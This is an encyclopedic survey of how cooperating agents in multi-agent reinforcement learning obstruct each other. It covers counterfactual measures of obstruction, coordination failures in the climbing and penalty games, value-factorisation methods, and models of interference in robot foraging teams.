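# Obstruction between cooperating agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

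## What it means for one cooperating agent to obstruct another

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Researchers apply it to systems such as fleets of warehouse robots, groups of drones and lines of self-driving cars. Agents that learn to work towards a common goal can still get in each other's way. For example, a warehouse robot might drive into a one-lane aisle, reach its goal and stop there, blocking a second robot from the same fleet whose goal is further along the aisle. The second robot would need 4 steps if the aisle were clear, but going around and entering from the far end takes 16. Its delivery is therefore 12 steps late, even though neither robot has broken down and the two are not competing.

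### The Markov game

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its environment at each time step and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point on, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. For example, a robot that receives −1 for every step until it reaches its goal will learn short routes if training succeeds. Without discounting, a four-step trip has a return of −4.

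The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state, a reward function for each agent and a discount factor. All agents act at once, and both the next state and every agent's reward depend on all their actions together, so a robot can take a good action and still do badly because of what a teammate did in the same step. The teammates are also learning, so from any one robot's point of view the environment keeps changing. In many versions each agent sees only part of the state, so the second robot may not find out about the parked one until it reaches the mouth of the aisle.

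Agents can all receive the same shared reward, or each can receive its own. Agents with individual rewards can still count as a team if the designer's aim is to raise the average reward. Suppose the first robot took 6 steps to reach its goal. With individual rewards, the two returns are −6 and −16, so it is clear that the second robot had the worse trip. With a shared reward that adds them up, both robots receive −22, instead of the −10 each would have received if the aisle had been clear. Du and colleagues call this problem credit assignment, meaning that a single team reward cannot show which agent's action earned it or which agent was unhelpful.

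### Obstruction as a comparison

To say that the first robot obstructed the second is to say that the second would have done better had the first behaved differently. So a definition has to name the different behaviour. Call the first agent i and the second j. Let π<sub>i</sub> be the policy that i actually follows, b<sub>i</sub> a baseline behaviour that i could have followed instead, and J<sub>j</sub> the return that j can expect, with the policies of j and everyone else held fixed. Then

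obstruction of j by i = J<sub>j</sub>(b<sub>i</sub>) − J<sub>j</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>).

A positive number means that i obstructs j, and a negative number means that i helps j. In the aisle example, with a clear passage as the baseline, j loses −4 − (−16) = 12 steps. J<sub>j</sub> has to be j's own score, even when training uses a shared reward, because the team's total also includes i's delivery.

Other work uses similar subtractions. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use the same form to measure the harm an AI assistant does to a bystander, but with the bystander's empowerment (roughly, its influence over its own future) in place of its return. Difference rewards, a common remedy for the credit assignment problem, reverse the order of the subtraction and apply it to the team's reward. They take the reward the team actually got and subtract the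 reward it would have got if agent i had taken a default action. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) acknowledges that the choice of default can be problematic. Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, adds that a hand-picked default requires detailed knowledge of the task and has to change from one task to the next.

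The aisle example shows how much this matters. The table is based on the assumptions that in half of all runs, a robot moving at random has cleared the aisle by the time its teammate arrives, and that a robot that delivers and then drives on delays its teammate by 2 steps.

| Baseline behaviour of the first robot | Teammate's steps under the baseline | Teammate's actual steps | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
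| Absent | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Idle from the start, at its charging point | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Idle from the moment it has parked | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Acting at random | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Delivers, then drives on | 6 | 16 | 10 |

The simplest baseline to state is the agent's absence. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) comes close to this by subtracting from the team's reward a baseline reward that does not depend on the agent's own actions. But removing the robot also removes its delivery, so the 12 steps are the delay from having a teammate in that aisle at all, which is more than the delay from parking there.

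An idle baseline can be defined in two ways. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which concerns the unintended effects of a single agent, distinguishes an agent that did nothing for the whole episode from one that does nothing from the previous step onwards. Under the first definition, the robot never leaves its charging point, and the obstruction is 12. Under the second, called stepwise, the robot is already in the aisle and doing nothing means staying there, so the obstruction is zero for as long as it stands still. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline partly because it guarantees that inaction carries no penalty. That suits an agent that might otherwise break things, but it is the wrong property for an agent whose fault is standing in the way. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative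 Side Effects* (2021) makes the general point that doing nothing is not always a safe policy.

Yang and colleagues give a uniformly random assistant as an example of an unbiased reference. In the aisle it yields 6 steps, but this figure depends on the floor plan. In a long aisle, a robot moving at random rarely finds its way out, so the measured obstruction shrinks towards zero even though the teammate waits just as long. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* describes a refinement that replaces the fixed default with an average over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by how often its current policy picks them. Huang instead draws the default from the agent's past actions. Both methods were built for training and work well there, but as measures of obstruction they would miss habits, because a robot that always parks in the aisle does no worse than its own average.

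The last row is probably the one a warehouse manager would care about, since the first robot still does its job. It is also the hardest to specify in general, because someone has to define what it means to do the job considerately.

The definition has two further limitations, whatever the baseline. First, it holds j's policy fixed, as Yang and colleagues also do for their bystander. If the second robot has learned, after many blocked trips, to take the detour every time, it needs 16 steps under every row of the table. The measured obstruction is then zero, even though the robot learned the detour only because of the parking. Second, the comparison requires two runs from the same starting point. Huang notes that difference rewards in their basic form need repeated access to a simulator for this reason, since a morning in a real warehouse can't be rerun with one robot behaving differently.

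### Forms of obstruction

In the aisle example, an agent obstructs others by occupying space. Some designers discourage this with a blocking penalty, a negative reward for an agent whose position keeps others from their goals. Holding a resource is similar, except that the resource can move. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that takes a tool from a shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it, while others who need the tool wait. Stepping aside doesn't help them, because the agent has to spend effort returning the tool. It has no reason to do so unless its reward includes something for the others' success.

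An agent can also undo a partner's work, for example by overwriting a file or moving a box that a teammate has just put in place. Yang and colleagues mention a coding assistant whose infrastructure changes help one developer and break other developers' workflows. Safety measures can also cause this kind of obstruction. An agent penalized for departing from an inaction baseline can collect its reward and then reverse the result to get back to the baseline, which the side-effects literature calls offsetting. This obstructs a teammate who was about to build on that result.

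Sometimes each agent's action is fine alone and only the combination fails. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tested this with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5. One was fine-tuned on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for models without the specialised training. The runs are few and GPT-4 wrote the training examples, so the percentages don't show how often this would happen on real roads, but the simulations do show how two drivers can both yield and still block an ambulance.

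Stopping for safety is the most awkward form of obstruction because the designer intended the behaviour. *Short-Term Guidance Algorithm on a Drone Road System* (2025) describes two drones in a lane that will soon close, both of which must move into the lane on the right. Each drone's cost calculation counts the other as a potential risk. The costs are equal, so the drones may both stop completely and be unable to proceed. The remedy is a priority term that exempts one drone from this caution and lets it change lanes first.

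### Accident, competition and sabotage

None of these agents is trying to harm its partner. Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. Conflict is any outcome between agents with partly different goals that could have been better for some and worse for none. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between sellers in a market. Two robots that each need the only charging dock have symmetrical goals but not the same goal, because they want different outcomes. Hammond and colleagues allow that miscoordination can also occur between agents that share many interests but do not have identical goals. They treat incompetence separately, so a robot that blocks the aisle because its wheel has jammed fits none of these three categories.

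Most obstruction between teammates is miscoordination, but whether a particular case is miscoordination or conflict depends on the reward function, which an observer can't determine just by watching the robots in the warehouse. If the two robots share a reward, the parked robot is a case of miscoordination. If they have individual rewards and the first robot would lose nothing by driving on, the same parking is conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because the second robot could have gained 10 steps without making the first worse off.

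Competition is easier to distinguish from obstruction between cooperating agents. When one agent's gain is by definition another's loss, blocking the opponent is good play. Hammond and colleagues exclude such settings from their account of failed cooperation. *MatrixWorld* (2023), a simulation platform for pursuit games, similarly distinguishes collisions between cooperating agents from collisions with an adversary. It treats the first kind as a clash of interests for which both sides are accountable.

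*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes what happens when a training method rewards one agent for lowering its partner's reward in a cooperative game. The agent picks an action that leaves its partner no good reply, which also ruins its own result in the game. The paper calls this self-sabotage, meaning behaviour against the agent's own incentive in the underlying game. Such behaviour alone does not show intent, because under a shared reward any obstruction that lowers the team's reward also lowers the obstructing agent's. Deliberate sabotage differs from the parked robot's obstruction in the training objective, which rewards a saboteur for its partner's loss but leaves that loss out for the robot.

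### Secondary risk

A delay of 12 steps is a small harm, and obstruction is interesting largely because of what may follow from it. "Secondary risk" is a convenient term for these later harms, but it has no settled meaning. The Project Management Institute's *PMI Lexicon of Project Management Terms* (2024) defines it as a risk that arises directly from a response to another risk. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models*, use it for harmful side effects when a language model has carried out a harmless request. For obstruction, a workable definition is a harm that follows from the obstruction beyond the immediate delay. This sometimes overlaps with the project-management definition, as when the two drones stopped in response to a risk and their stopping caused the deadlock.

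An obstruction can cause further harm by creating a new conflict. In the example, the second robot detours around the parked robot's aisle and crosses the path of a third. *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes* (2010) describes a similar domino effect, in which one aircraft's manoeuvre forces another aircraft to manoeuvre.

A blockage can also spread. If the second robot waits in the aisle instead of going round, any robot behind it has to wait too. If the parked robot's next job lies back the way it came, the two robots each wait for the other to move. This is a deadlock, in which agents wait on each other in a circle and none can proceed. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, lists lost throughput (the number of tasks the whole fleet completes per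 unit of time) and lower reliability among the effects. Losses can also spread without a queue. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) proposes a way to measure how much of an action's effect comes through the behaviour of other agents, and reports that this share is often large.

The loss may fall on someone outside the team, like the ambulance in Hammond and colleagues' simulations. Yang and colleagues imagine a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms. This improves the manager's calendar but makes it harder for other people to arrange their own work, which a score covering only the assistant and its user does not measure.

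Obstruction can also distort the scores that designers use to train and evaluate a team. The shared return of −22 penalises the second robot for a detour it could not avoid, so training may change the wrong robot's policy. In evaluation, a shared score can hide how the losses are divided. *Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution with Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of drones that learn to keep a safe distance, reports only the overall reward, on the ground that the agents are cooperative. That is reasonable for judging whether the group stays safe, but it does not show whether one drone makes all the detours. Individual losses are harder to detect in larger teams. In a fleet of 100 robots, one robot's loss of 12 steps changes the average by 0.12.

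## Theory: why agents that share a reward still learn to get in each other's way

If the robot that parks in the aisle gets the same reward as the other robot, their goals no longer conflict, which removes one cause of obstruction. But each robot still has to learn, by trying its own actions, which ones fit with what the other is doing, while the other is also still learning.

A shared-reward game would be much easier for a central planner that chose both robots' actions. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that for such a planner the game is an ordinary single-agent problem in which every action is a pair, so the planner only has to pick the best pair. Two independent learners each control only one action in the pair, so they can end up with a poor combination even though they share a reward.

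### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) reduces the problem to a repeated matrix game in which two agents pick actions simultaneously and both receive the reward in the corresponding cell. In the climbing game, agent A picks the column and agent B picks the row.

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
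| **b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The pair (a0, b0) gives a reward of 11, and (a1, b1) gives 7. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning neither agent can raise the reward by changing only its own action.

An independent learner keeps a running average of the rewards that followed each of its own actions and ignores what its partner did. Early in training the partner acts more or less at random, so A's averages are the column means and B's are the row means.

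| Action | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| a0 or b0 | (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3 | (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3 |
| a1 or b1 | (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 = −7.7 | (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.7 |
| a2 or b2 | (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 3.7 | (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.7 |

Each agent's half of the best pair looks terrible, and the safe, mediocre action looks best, an effect called relative overgeneralization. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it as a push to underestimate an action because it has brought low rewards, even though perfect coordination on it would bring higher rewards. This happens because each agent averages an action's rewards over its partner's choices. The rewards for a0 range over 41 points and those for b2 over only 5, so uncertainty about the partner counts against a0 far more than against b2.

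In Claus and Boutilier's runs, the agents began at (a2, b2), which gave a reward of 5. While A kept to a2, B discovered that b1 raised the reward to 6. A then discovered that a1 raised it to 7, and they stayed there. To get from 7 to 11, both agents would have to switch in the same round, because the reward drops to −30 if only one switches. Claus and Boutilier also proved that such learners almost surely reach an equilibrium, provided that they reduce their exploration in the right way. This may not be the best equilibrium, and the reduced exploration is part of the problem, since it makes a chance simultaneous switch rarer as training goes on.

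Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, formally define an equilibrium as shadowed by another joint policy if one agent leaving the equilibrium can get a lower reward than the worst that one agent can get by leaving the other policy. Leaving (a0, b0) can bring −30, whereas leaving (a2, b2) never brings less than 0, so (a0, b0) is shadowed. (a1, b1) is also shadowed, but the learners still reach it because the cell worth 6 is an intermediate step towards it. Garrido-Merchán works through a similar game without that step. Its equilibria are worth 10, 6 and 4, and a pair of independent learners settles on the one worth 4.

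At (a1, b1), neither agent obstructs the other in the sense defined earlier, even though the team earns 7 instead of 11. The shared reward is the only score in a matrix game, and neither agent can improve it by changing its action alone, so the obstruction is zero or negative under every baseline. A measure that varies one agent's behaviour at a time cannot detect this kind of loss. It would also miss the loss if two robots carried boxes separately because their early attempts to lift a crate together had gone wrong.

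### Choosing between equally good equilibria

Claus and Boutilier's penalty game has two best pairs instead of one. The number k is zero or negative.

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **b1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **b2** | k | 0 | 10 |

With a random partner, a0 and a2 each average (10 + k) / 3 and a1 averages 2/3, so the middle action looks best when k is below −8. For k = −100, Claus and Boutilier were too pessimistic in considering it virtually certain that the agents would settle on the pair worth 2. At the same penalty, Matignon and colleagues' agents reached a best pair in 97% of 500 trials using ordinary Q-learning, the standard way of learning the value of each action. But the researchers had to carefully tune how fast exploration faded, and changing a single setting could turn success into failure.

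With k = 0 there is no penalty, but the agents still have to choose between two best pairs. If A plays a0 and B plays b2, each has picked an action that belongs to a best pair, but together they earn nothing. Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor have the same problem. They pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. If one keeps right and the other left, they end up on the same side and collide.

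Claus and Boutilier tested a game of this form, with a reward of 10 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Under random play both actions average 5, so neither agent has a reason to prefer either until chance differences in early experience break the tie. The agents coordinated quickly, and in 100 trials they settled on each of the two conventions about half the time. Training two agents together therefore solves the problem for that pair, but if a designer combines one agent from each of two such pairs, there is an even chance that they follow different conventions. Because self-play cannot reveal this mismatch, designers can use cross-play, which tests agents with partners trained separately. The two copies of GPT-3.5 that pulled over to opposite sides for an ambulance had likewise each learned a convention that works among drivers who share it.

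Game theorists call the general problem equilibrium selection. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) notes that standard policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in the direction of higher reward, converge once they are near a stable equilibrium, but that this does not determine which equilibrium they reach. The paper adds a correction for how each agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns. Under certain conditions, this raises the probability of reaching a chosen equilibrium, and the paper's experiments, mostly in small games, support the theory. The correction should help most when one equilibrium is clearly better. When the equilibria are equally good, as with left and right, the agents need a convention from somewhere else, such as a traffic rule.

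### A partner that is also learning

The guarantees of single-agent learning methods assume a stationary environment, one whose rules stay fixed. Garrido-Merchán shows that an agent faces such an environment when its partners' policies are fixed, and that its optimal policy is then the best reply to those policies. When the partners are also learning, the best reply keeps changing. In the climbing game, for example, A's best reply is a2 while B plays b2, but it becomes a1 once B switches to b1.

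Old experience then becomes misleading. Claus and Boutilier describe learners that watch their partner's actions and form beliefs from the whole history. After B switches to b1, A keeps playing the wrong reply until it has seen b1 often enough to outweigh all the earlier rounds of b2. Similarly, a warehouse robot that has learned to drive around a parked teammate could keep taking the detour long after the teammate has stopped parking there.

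Exploration makes this worse, especially in large teams. Matignon and colleagues point out that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one of them is exploring with probability 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With ε = 0.1, that is 19% of steps for two agents and 88% for twenty. An agent in a team of twenty therefore rarely sees how its teammates behave when none of them is exploring. If it adapts to every exploratory action, its own changes disturb the others in turn.

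### Whose action caused the loss?

In the climbing game, the credit assignment problem can make an agent change its own action after a loss its partner caused. Suppose A and B have settled on (a1, b1), worth 7, and B tries b0 once. Both receive −30. If A moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, its value for a1 drops from 7 to 3.3. A has also learned that a2 yields 6 against b1, so it switches to a2, even though a1 is still the better response to b1. When B returns to b1, A's switch obstructs it, and the team receives 6 instead of 7.

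An agent that sees only its own action and the common reward cannot tell whether a change in reward came from a teammate's new policy, a teammate's one-step exploration, or noise in the environment. Matignon and colleagues add that in fully cooperative games an agent's reward often depends much less on its own actions than on its teammates' actions. Difference rewards help with this.

Agents can still fail to coordinate when they observe each other's actions. Some of Claus and Boutilier's agents observed every joint action and learned a separate value for each cell of the table, so they could learn that (a0, b0) gives a reward of 11. They did little better than the independent learners because they still chose actions by average value, weighted by how likely they estimated each of their partner's actions to be, and they estimated that the partner was unlikely to play its part of (a0, b0).

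### Optimistic and lenient learners

If averaging over the partner's mistakes causes the trouble, an agent can stop averaging. In distributed Q-learning, an agent raises its estimate of an action when a result exceeds that estimate and ignores lower results. In the climbing game, A's estimates then become 11, 7 and 6, B's become 11, 7 and 5, and together they choose the best pair of actions. The method assumes that a bad reward always comes from the partner's exploration and that the partner will eventually choose the matching action.

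Claus and Boutilier found that purely optimistic agents did poorly in the penalty game, where two actions both have a best result of 10. Agents that weighted their optimism by how likely the partner was to match reached a best pair of actions every time, but they had to see the partner's actions. Under the simpler rule of distributed Q-learning, an agent keeps its current action until it finds a strictly better one. Matignon and colleagues cite a proof that distributed Q-learning finds optimal policies whenever the environment is deterministic, so Garrido-Merchán's claim that no convergence theorem justifies optimistic methods of this kind is too strong.

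Optimistic learning fails in noisy environments because an optimist cannot distinguish a good action from a lucky one. More moderate methods therefore let bad results count a little. A hysteretic learner uses a smaller learning rate when a result is worse than its current estimate than when it is better. If A had moved its value for a1 only a hundredth of the way towards the −30 in the example above, that value would have fallen from 7 to 6.63, still above the 6 for a2, and A would have kept choosing a1. A lenient learner ignores low rewards at first and takes more account of them as it gains experience with an action. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learners out of their tests because the settings were too hard to tune. They did test recursive FMQ, which values an action somewhere between its average and best results, depending on how often the best result occurs. The table gives the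 percentage of their trials that ended at a best pair.

| Learner | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game, fixed rewards | Climbing game, partly random rewards | Climbing game, fully random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 97 | 16 | not given | not given |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 7 | not given |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |

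In the partly random version, the pair (a1, b1) pays one of two equally likely rewards that average 7. Optimistic agents remember the higher one, which is enough to lower distributed Q-learning from 100% to 7%. This matters for physical robots, whose travel times vary for many reasons unrelated to teammates. A purely optimistic robot would keep rating a crowded junction by its fastest trip. Recursive FMQ handles noise best, but it was designed only for matrix games, so it can't be applied directly to a warehouse.

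### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Designers can also give the learning algorithm information that the agents will not have after deployment. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm uses all the agents' observations, and often their actions, during training, usually in a simulator. Once deployed, each agent acts only on its own observations.

Value factorisation methods learn a value for the joint action, built from a separate score for each agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the scores up. QMIX allows more complicated combinations, as long as raising one agent's score never lowers the total. Each agent can then pick the action with its own highest score. This works if an action that is good with one choice by the partner is also good with the others, which is not the case in the climbing game. With all nine cells weighted equally,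 the best additive fit to the game's table gives (a0, b0) a value of −9.2 and (a2, b2) a value of 8.8.

Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found almost the same thing in a trained network. In their best VDN run, the network estimated the value of the action pair worth 11 at about −9, and the agents chose a pair worth 6. They tested nine algorithms on the climbing game, with 30 training runs each. The two that used a single controller for both agents consistently found the best pair. QMIX found it only occasionally, apparently by coincidence. A method that gave both agents full information but let each choose its action separately settled on the pair worth 7 every time.

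Another approach keeps a separate policy for each agent and trains all of them with a central critic, a component that uses information about the whole team to estimate how well it is doing. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a central critic does not lead agents out of the trap any more easily than separate critics do, because the individual policies cannot make effective use of the critic's extra information. This is consistent with Bhustali and colleagues' results, in which their method with a central critic usually ended at 7 and the runs that reached 11 were outliers.

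Bhustali and colleagues also tested the algorithms on a task closer to engineering practice, maintaining a system of four deteriorating parts with one agent per part. When all four parts had to work, the algorithms that let agents choose separately cost on average only 0.3% more than a near-optimal central plan. When one working part was enough, the average extra cost rose to 10.3%. With such redundancy, whether an agent should repair its part depends on whether another agent is already repairing one. In a simplified version with two broken parts, only one of which is needed, they prove that VDN has both agents carry out repairs. This duplicated work has the same source as agents blocking each other's paths. The learned policies still beat the best hand-designed maintenance rule by a wide margin, so a team that makes these mistakes can still be well worth deploying.

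### Can newer algorithms escape?

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses where value factorisation can converge and shows that several methods designed to fix QMIX's limitations can still fail. QPLEX can settle on poor joint actions, weighted QMIX sometimes cannot stay at the best joint action, and ResQ can find the best one and then lose it. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) describes additive and monotonic factorisation as prone to relative overgeneralization.

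Tao and colleagues tested this in a pursuit task in which eight agents chase prey and at least two must cooperate to make a capture. An agent that attempts a capture alone is penalized. Every method did well when there was no penalty. As the penalty grew, the return of agents trained with existing methods fell to around zero. These agents stopped trying to capture anything, just as agents in the climbing game settle for the safe action.

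Tao and colleagues' method chooses joint actions in several rounds. In each round after the first, every option that is no better than the previous choice counts as zero, so the punished combinations around a good action no longer lower its value. The method still performed best in the pursuit task at the highest penalty, and it consistently found the optimum in random one-step games with three agents and five actions each. With five agents and eight actions each, it still did better than the other methods but struggled because rewarding combinations were too rare to find. The agents must exchange their tentative choices before they act, which Tao and colleagues compare to several rounds of communication. The result therefore does not show that agents who choose separately can learn to take a good action despite the penalties around it.

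Agents can also learn the worse action even when the better one has the higher average reward. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, give an example in which two agents each choose A or B. Both get 12 if they both play A, and 2 if they both play B. If they mismatch, the one that played A gets 0 and the other gets 6. Against a random partner, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so both agents should learn to play A. But if they happen to mismatch in all four of the rounds they play, each playing A twice and B twice, they see only 0 for A and 6 for B, and both move towards B. Corrado and Hanna add a central controller that chooses actions during training so that the missing combinations get played, which raised the probability of reaching the best outcome by 10% to 20%. They present it as a first step because the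 number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

All of these remedies need some coordination from outside the individual learner. Agents can avoid the small traps if they can share a controller, compare plans before acting, or at least train under a common sampler. None of this work offers a reliable remedy for agents that train and act separately in a noisy environment.

### What a payoff table leaves out

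In a matrix game, the agents lose 30 points for a mismatch and the next round starts afresh. By contrast, a robot that jams an aisle changes what every other robot can do next, and the jam lasts until something clears it. Claus and Boutilier named this as the next problem to solve. When a task has many stages, the value of an action taken now depends on whether the agents will coordinate later, which they cannot yet know.

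The table also does not represent physical space, so it cannot show a detour that leads into a third robot's path, or a queue that builds up behind two robots waiting for each other. Since both agents always receive the same reward, it cannot show one of them bearing the whole delay either.

Matrix games probably make coordination look harder than it is in one respect, because the agents choose simultaneously and cannot watch each other. Two robots approaching in a corridor usually can, so one may see the other start to move right and do the same. Being able to react also makes livelock possible, where both robots repeatedly sidestep into each other's path, which a one-move game cannot represent. The game's designer also chooses the size of the penalty, k. The penalty game goes from easy to hard as k falls from 0 to −100, and only experiments with real or simulated movement can show whether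 a given warehouse resembles the easy version or the hard one.

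## Mathematical models of interference in growing robot teams

Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how robots in a shared space slow each other down, mostly using foraging tasks. In foraging, a group of robots searches an area for items and carries them to a collection point called home. Warehouse order picking is a commercial version. Each robot can do the job alone, so ten robots would collect ten times as much as one if items were plentiful and the robots never got in each other's way. Groups usually collect less than that, and beyond a certain size, adding a robot can reduce the total.

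### Time lost to avoidance

In *Interference as a Tool for Designing and Evaluating Multi-Robot Controllers*, Goldberg and Mataric (1997) measured interference between robots to help choose between designs for a foraging team. Later researchers mostly measure it as lost time. In *Adaptive Robot Coordination using Interference Metrics*, Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus counted the total time robots spent resolving conflicts over space and found that groups with less interference were more productive.

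Each encounter is brief. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, model robots that stop when they sense another robot nearby, turn through a random angle and drive on, which takes about 3 seconds. At any moment each robot is searching, carrying an item home or avoiding another robot, and the equations track the average number of robots in each state. Encounters are twice as frequent on the way home as during the search, because the robots crowd together near home. An uninterrupted trip home takes 16 seconds. For a group of N robots, Lerman and colleagues estimate the actual trip time as

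16 × (1 + 0.08 × 3 × N) seconds,

where 0.08 is the rate per second at which a robot meets each of the others and 3 is the length of an avoidance manoeuvre. The trip takes about 35 seconds in a group of five and 54 seconds in a group of ten. The formula slightly overstates the delay because N includes the robot itself. On the other hand, it keeps the manoeuvre at 3 seconds, and in simulations the time lost per encounter grew with the group, since a robot in a crowd often had to dodge several times in a row.

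With that growth included, the model agreed well with simulations in which one to ten robots collected 20 pucks. As the group grew, the time to clear the arena fell to a minimum and then rose. Each robot's efficiency fell with every robot added, even while the group was still getting faster.

The layout has a large effect on where that minimum lies. Lerman and colleagues compare their results with those of Sugawara and coworkers, who found no such minimum for non-communicating robots. Doubling the group halved the time. Sugawara's group had put home in the centre of the arena, where robots can approach from all sides, whereas in Lerman's study it was at the edge. An earlier paper, *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots* (Lerman and Galstyan, 2002), also modelled robots that only pick items up and never deliver them, and the performance of those groups kept improving with size.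 Much of the interference in foraging therefore seems to come from sending every robot to the same place. The simulations in *A Scalable and Adaptable Multiple-Place Foraging Algorithm for Ant-Inspired Robot Swarms* (2016) fit this explanation. The time each robot lost to collisions per item collected rose with swarm size, but it was lower when the robots had several collection points.

The robots' avoidance rule also affects how large a group can usefully grow. In *A Study of Scalability Properties in Robotic Teams*, Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus compare robot groups with the economic law of marginal returns, under which each added worker contributes less than the one before. They found that productivity rose up to a certain group size and then dropped, and that this size differed between coordination methods. The same researchers' *A Study of Marginal Performance Properties in Robotic Groups*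 describes earlier foraging results by Rybski and colleagues that look roughly logarithmic, with ever smaller gains but no fall. The groups in such experiments may be too small to reach the peak.

### Formulas for team size and output

Hamann (2013), in *Towards Swarm Calculus*, proposes a single formula for how a swarm's performance depends on its size N:

performance = k × N<sup>b</sup> × e<sup>cN</sup>.

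The factor N<sup>b</sup> represents the benefit of more robots, and e<sup>cN</sup>, with c negative, represents interference. The curve peaks at N = −b/c. Hamann fitted the formula to Lerman and Galstyan's foraging data and obtained b = 1.24 and c = −0.20, which puts the peak at about 6.2 robots. On the fitted curve, six robots do the work of about 3.4 lone robots, and ten do the work of 2.9.

Hamann's formula summarises the data well but doesn't explain them. He argues for an exponential loss because in a dense crowd, one robot's avoidance manoeuvre sets off manoeuvres by several others. But he also chose the exponential because it fitted best, and a curve with this many adjustable numbers can fit many humped data sets. The fitted values are also hard to interpret. A value of b above 1 would normally mean that, interference aside, two robots achieve more than twice as much as one, which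 is implausible for robots that collect items independently. Hamann himself doubts whether the parameters should be read so directly.

Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, use a formula from parallel computing instead, the universal scalability law:

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1)).

C(N) is the team's output, measured in multiples of what one robot produces alone. a represents contention, or competition for a shared resource such as the entrance to home. b, unrelated to Hamann's, represents the overhead of keeping the robots coordinated, which grows with the number of pairs of robots. With the illustrative values a = 0.05 and b = 0.005, the denominator for 14 robots is 1 + 0.65 + 0.91 = 2.56, so the output is 14 / 2.56 ≈ 5.5.

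| Robots | Team output | Output per robot | Change if one more robot joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.89 |
| 5 | 3.85 | 0.77 | +0.44 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 0.53 | +0.10 |
| 14 | 5.47 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| 20 | 5.19 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| 30 | 4.41 | 0.15 | −0.08 |

Output peaks at N = √((1 − a)/b), which is 13.8 here. If b were zero, each extra robot would still increase output, which would approach 1/a = 20. Contention alone therefore produces diminishing returns, and total output falls only when the pairwise term is included.

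Counting each robot's deliveries does not reveal which robot pushed the team past its peak total output. In a team of 15, each robot, including the fifteenth, delivers 0.36 of a lone robot's output. But adding the fifteenth reduces the others' combined output by 0.38, so the total is 0.01 lower than it was with 14.

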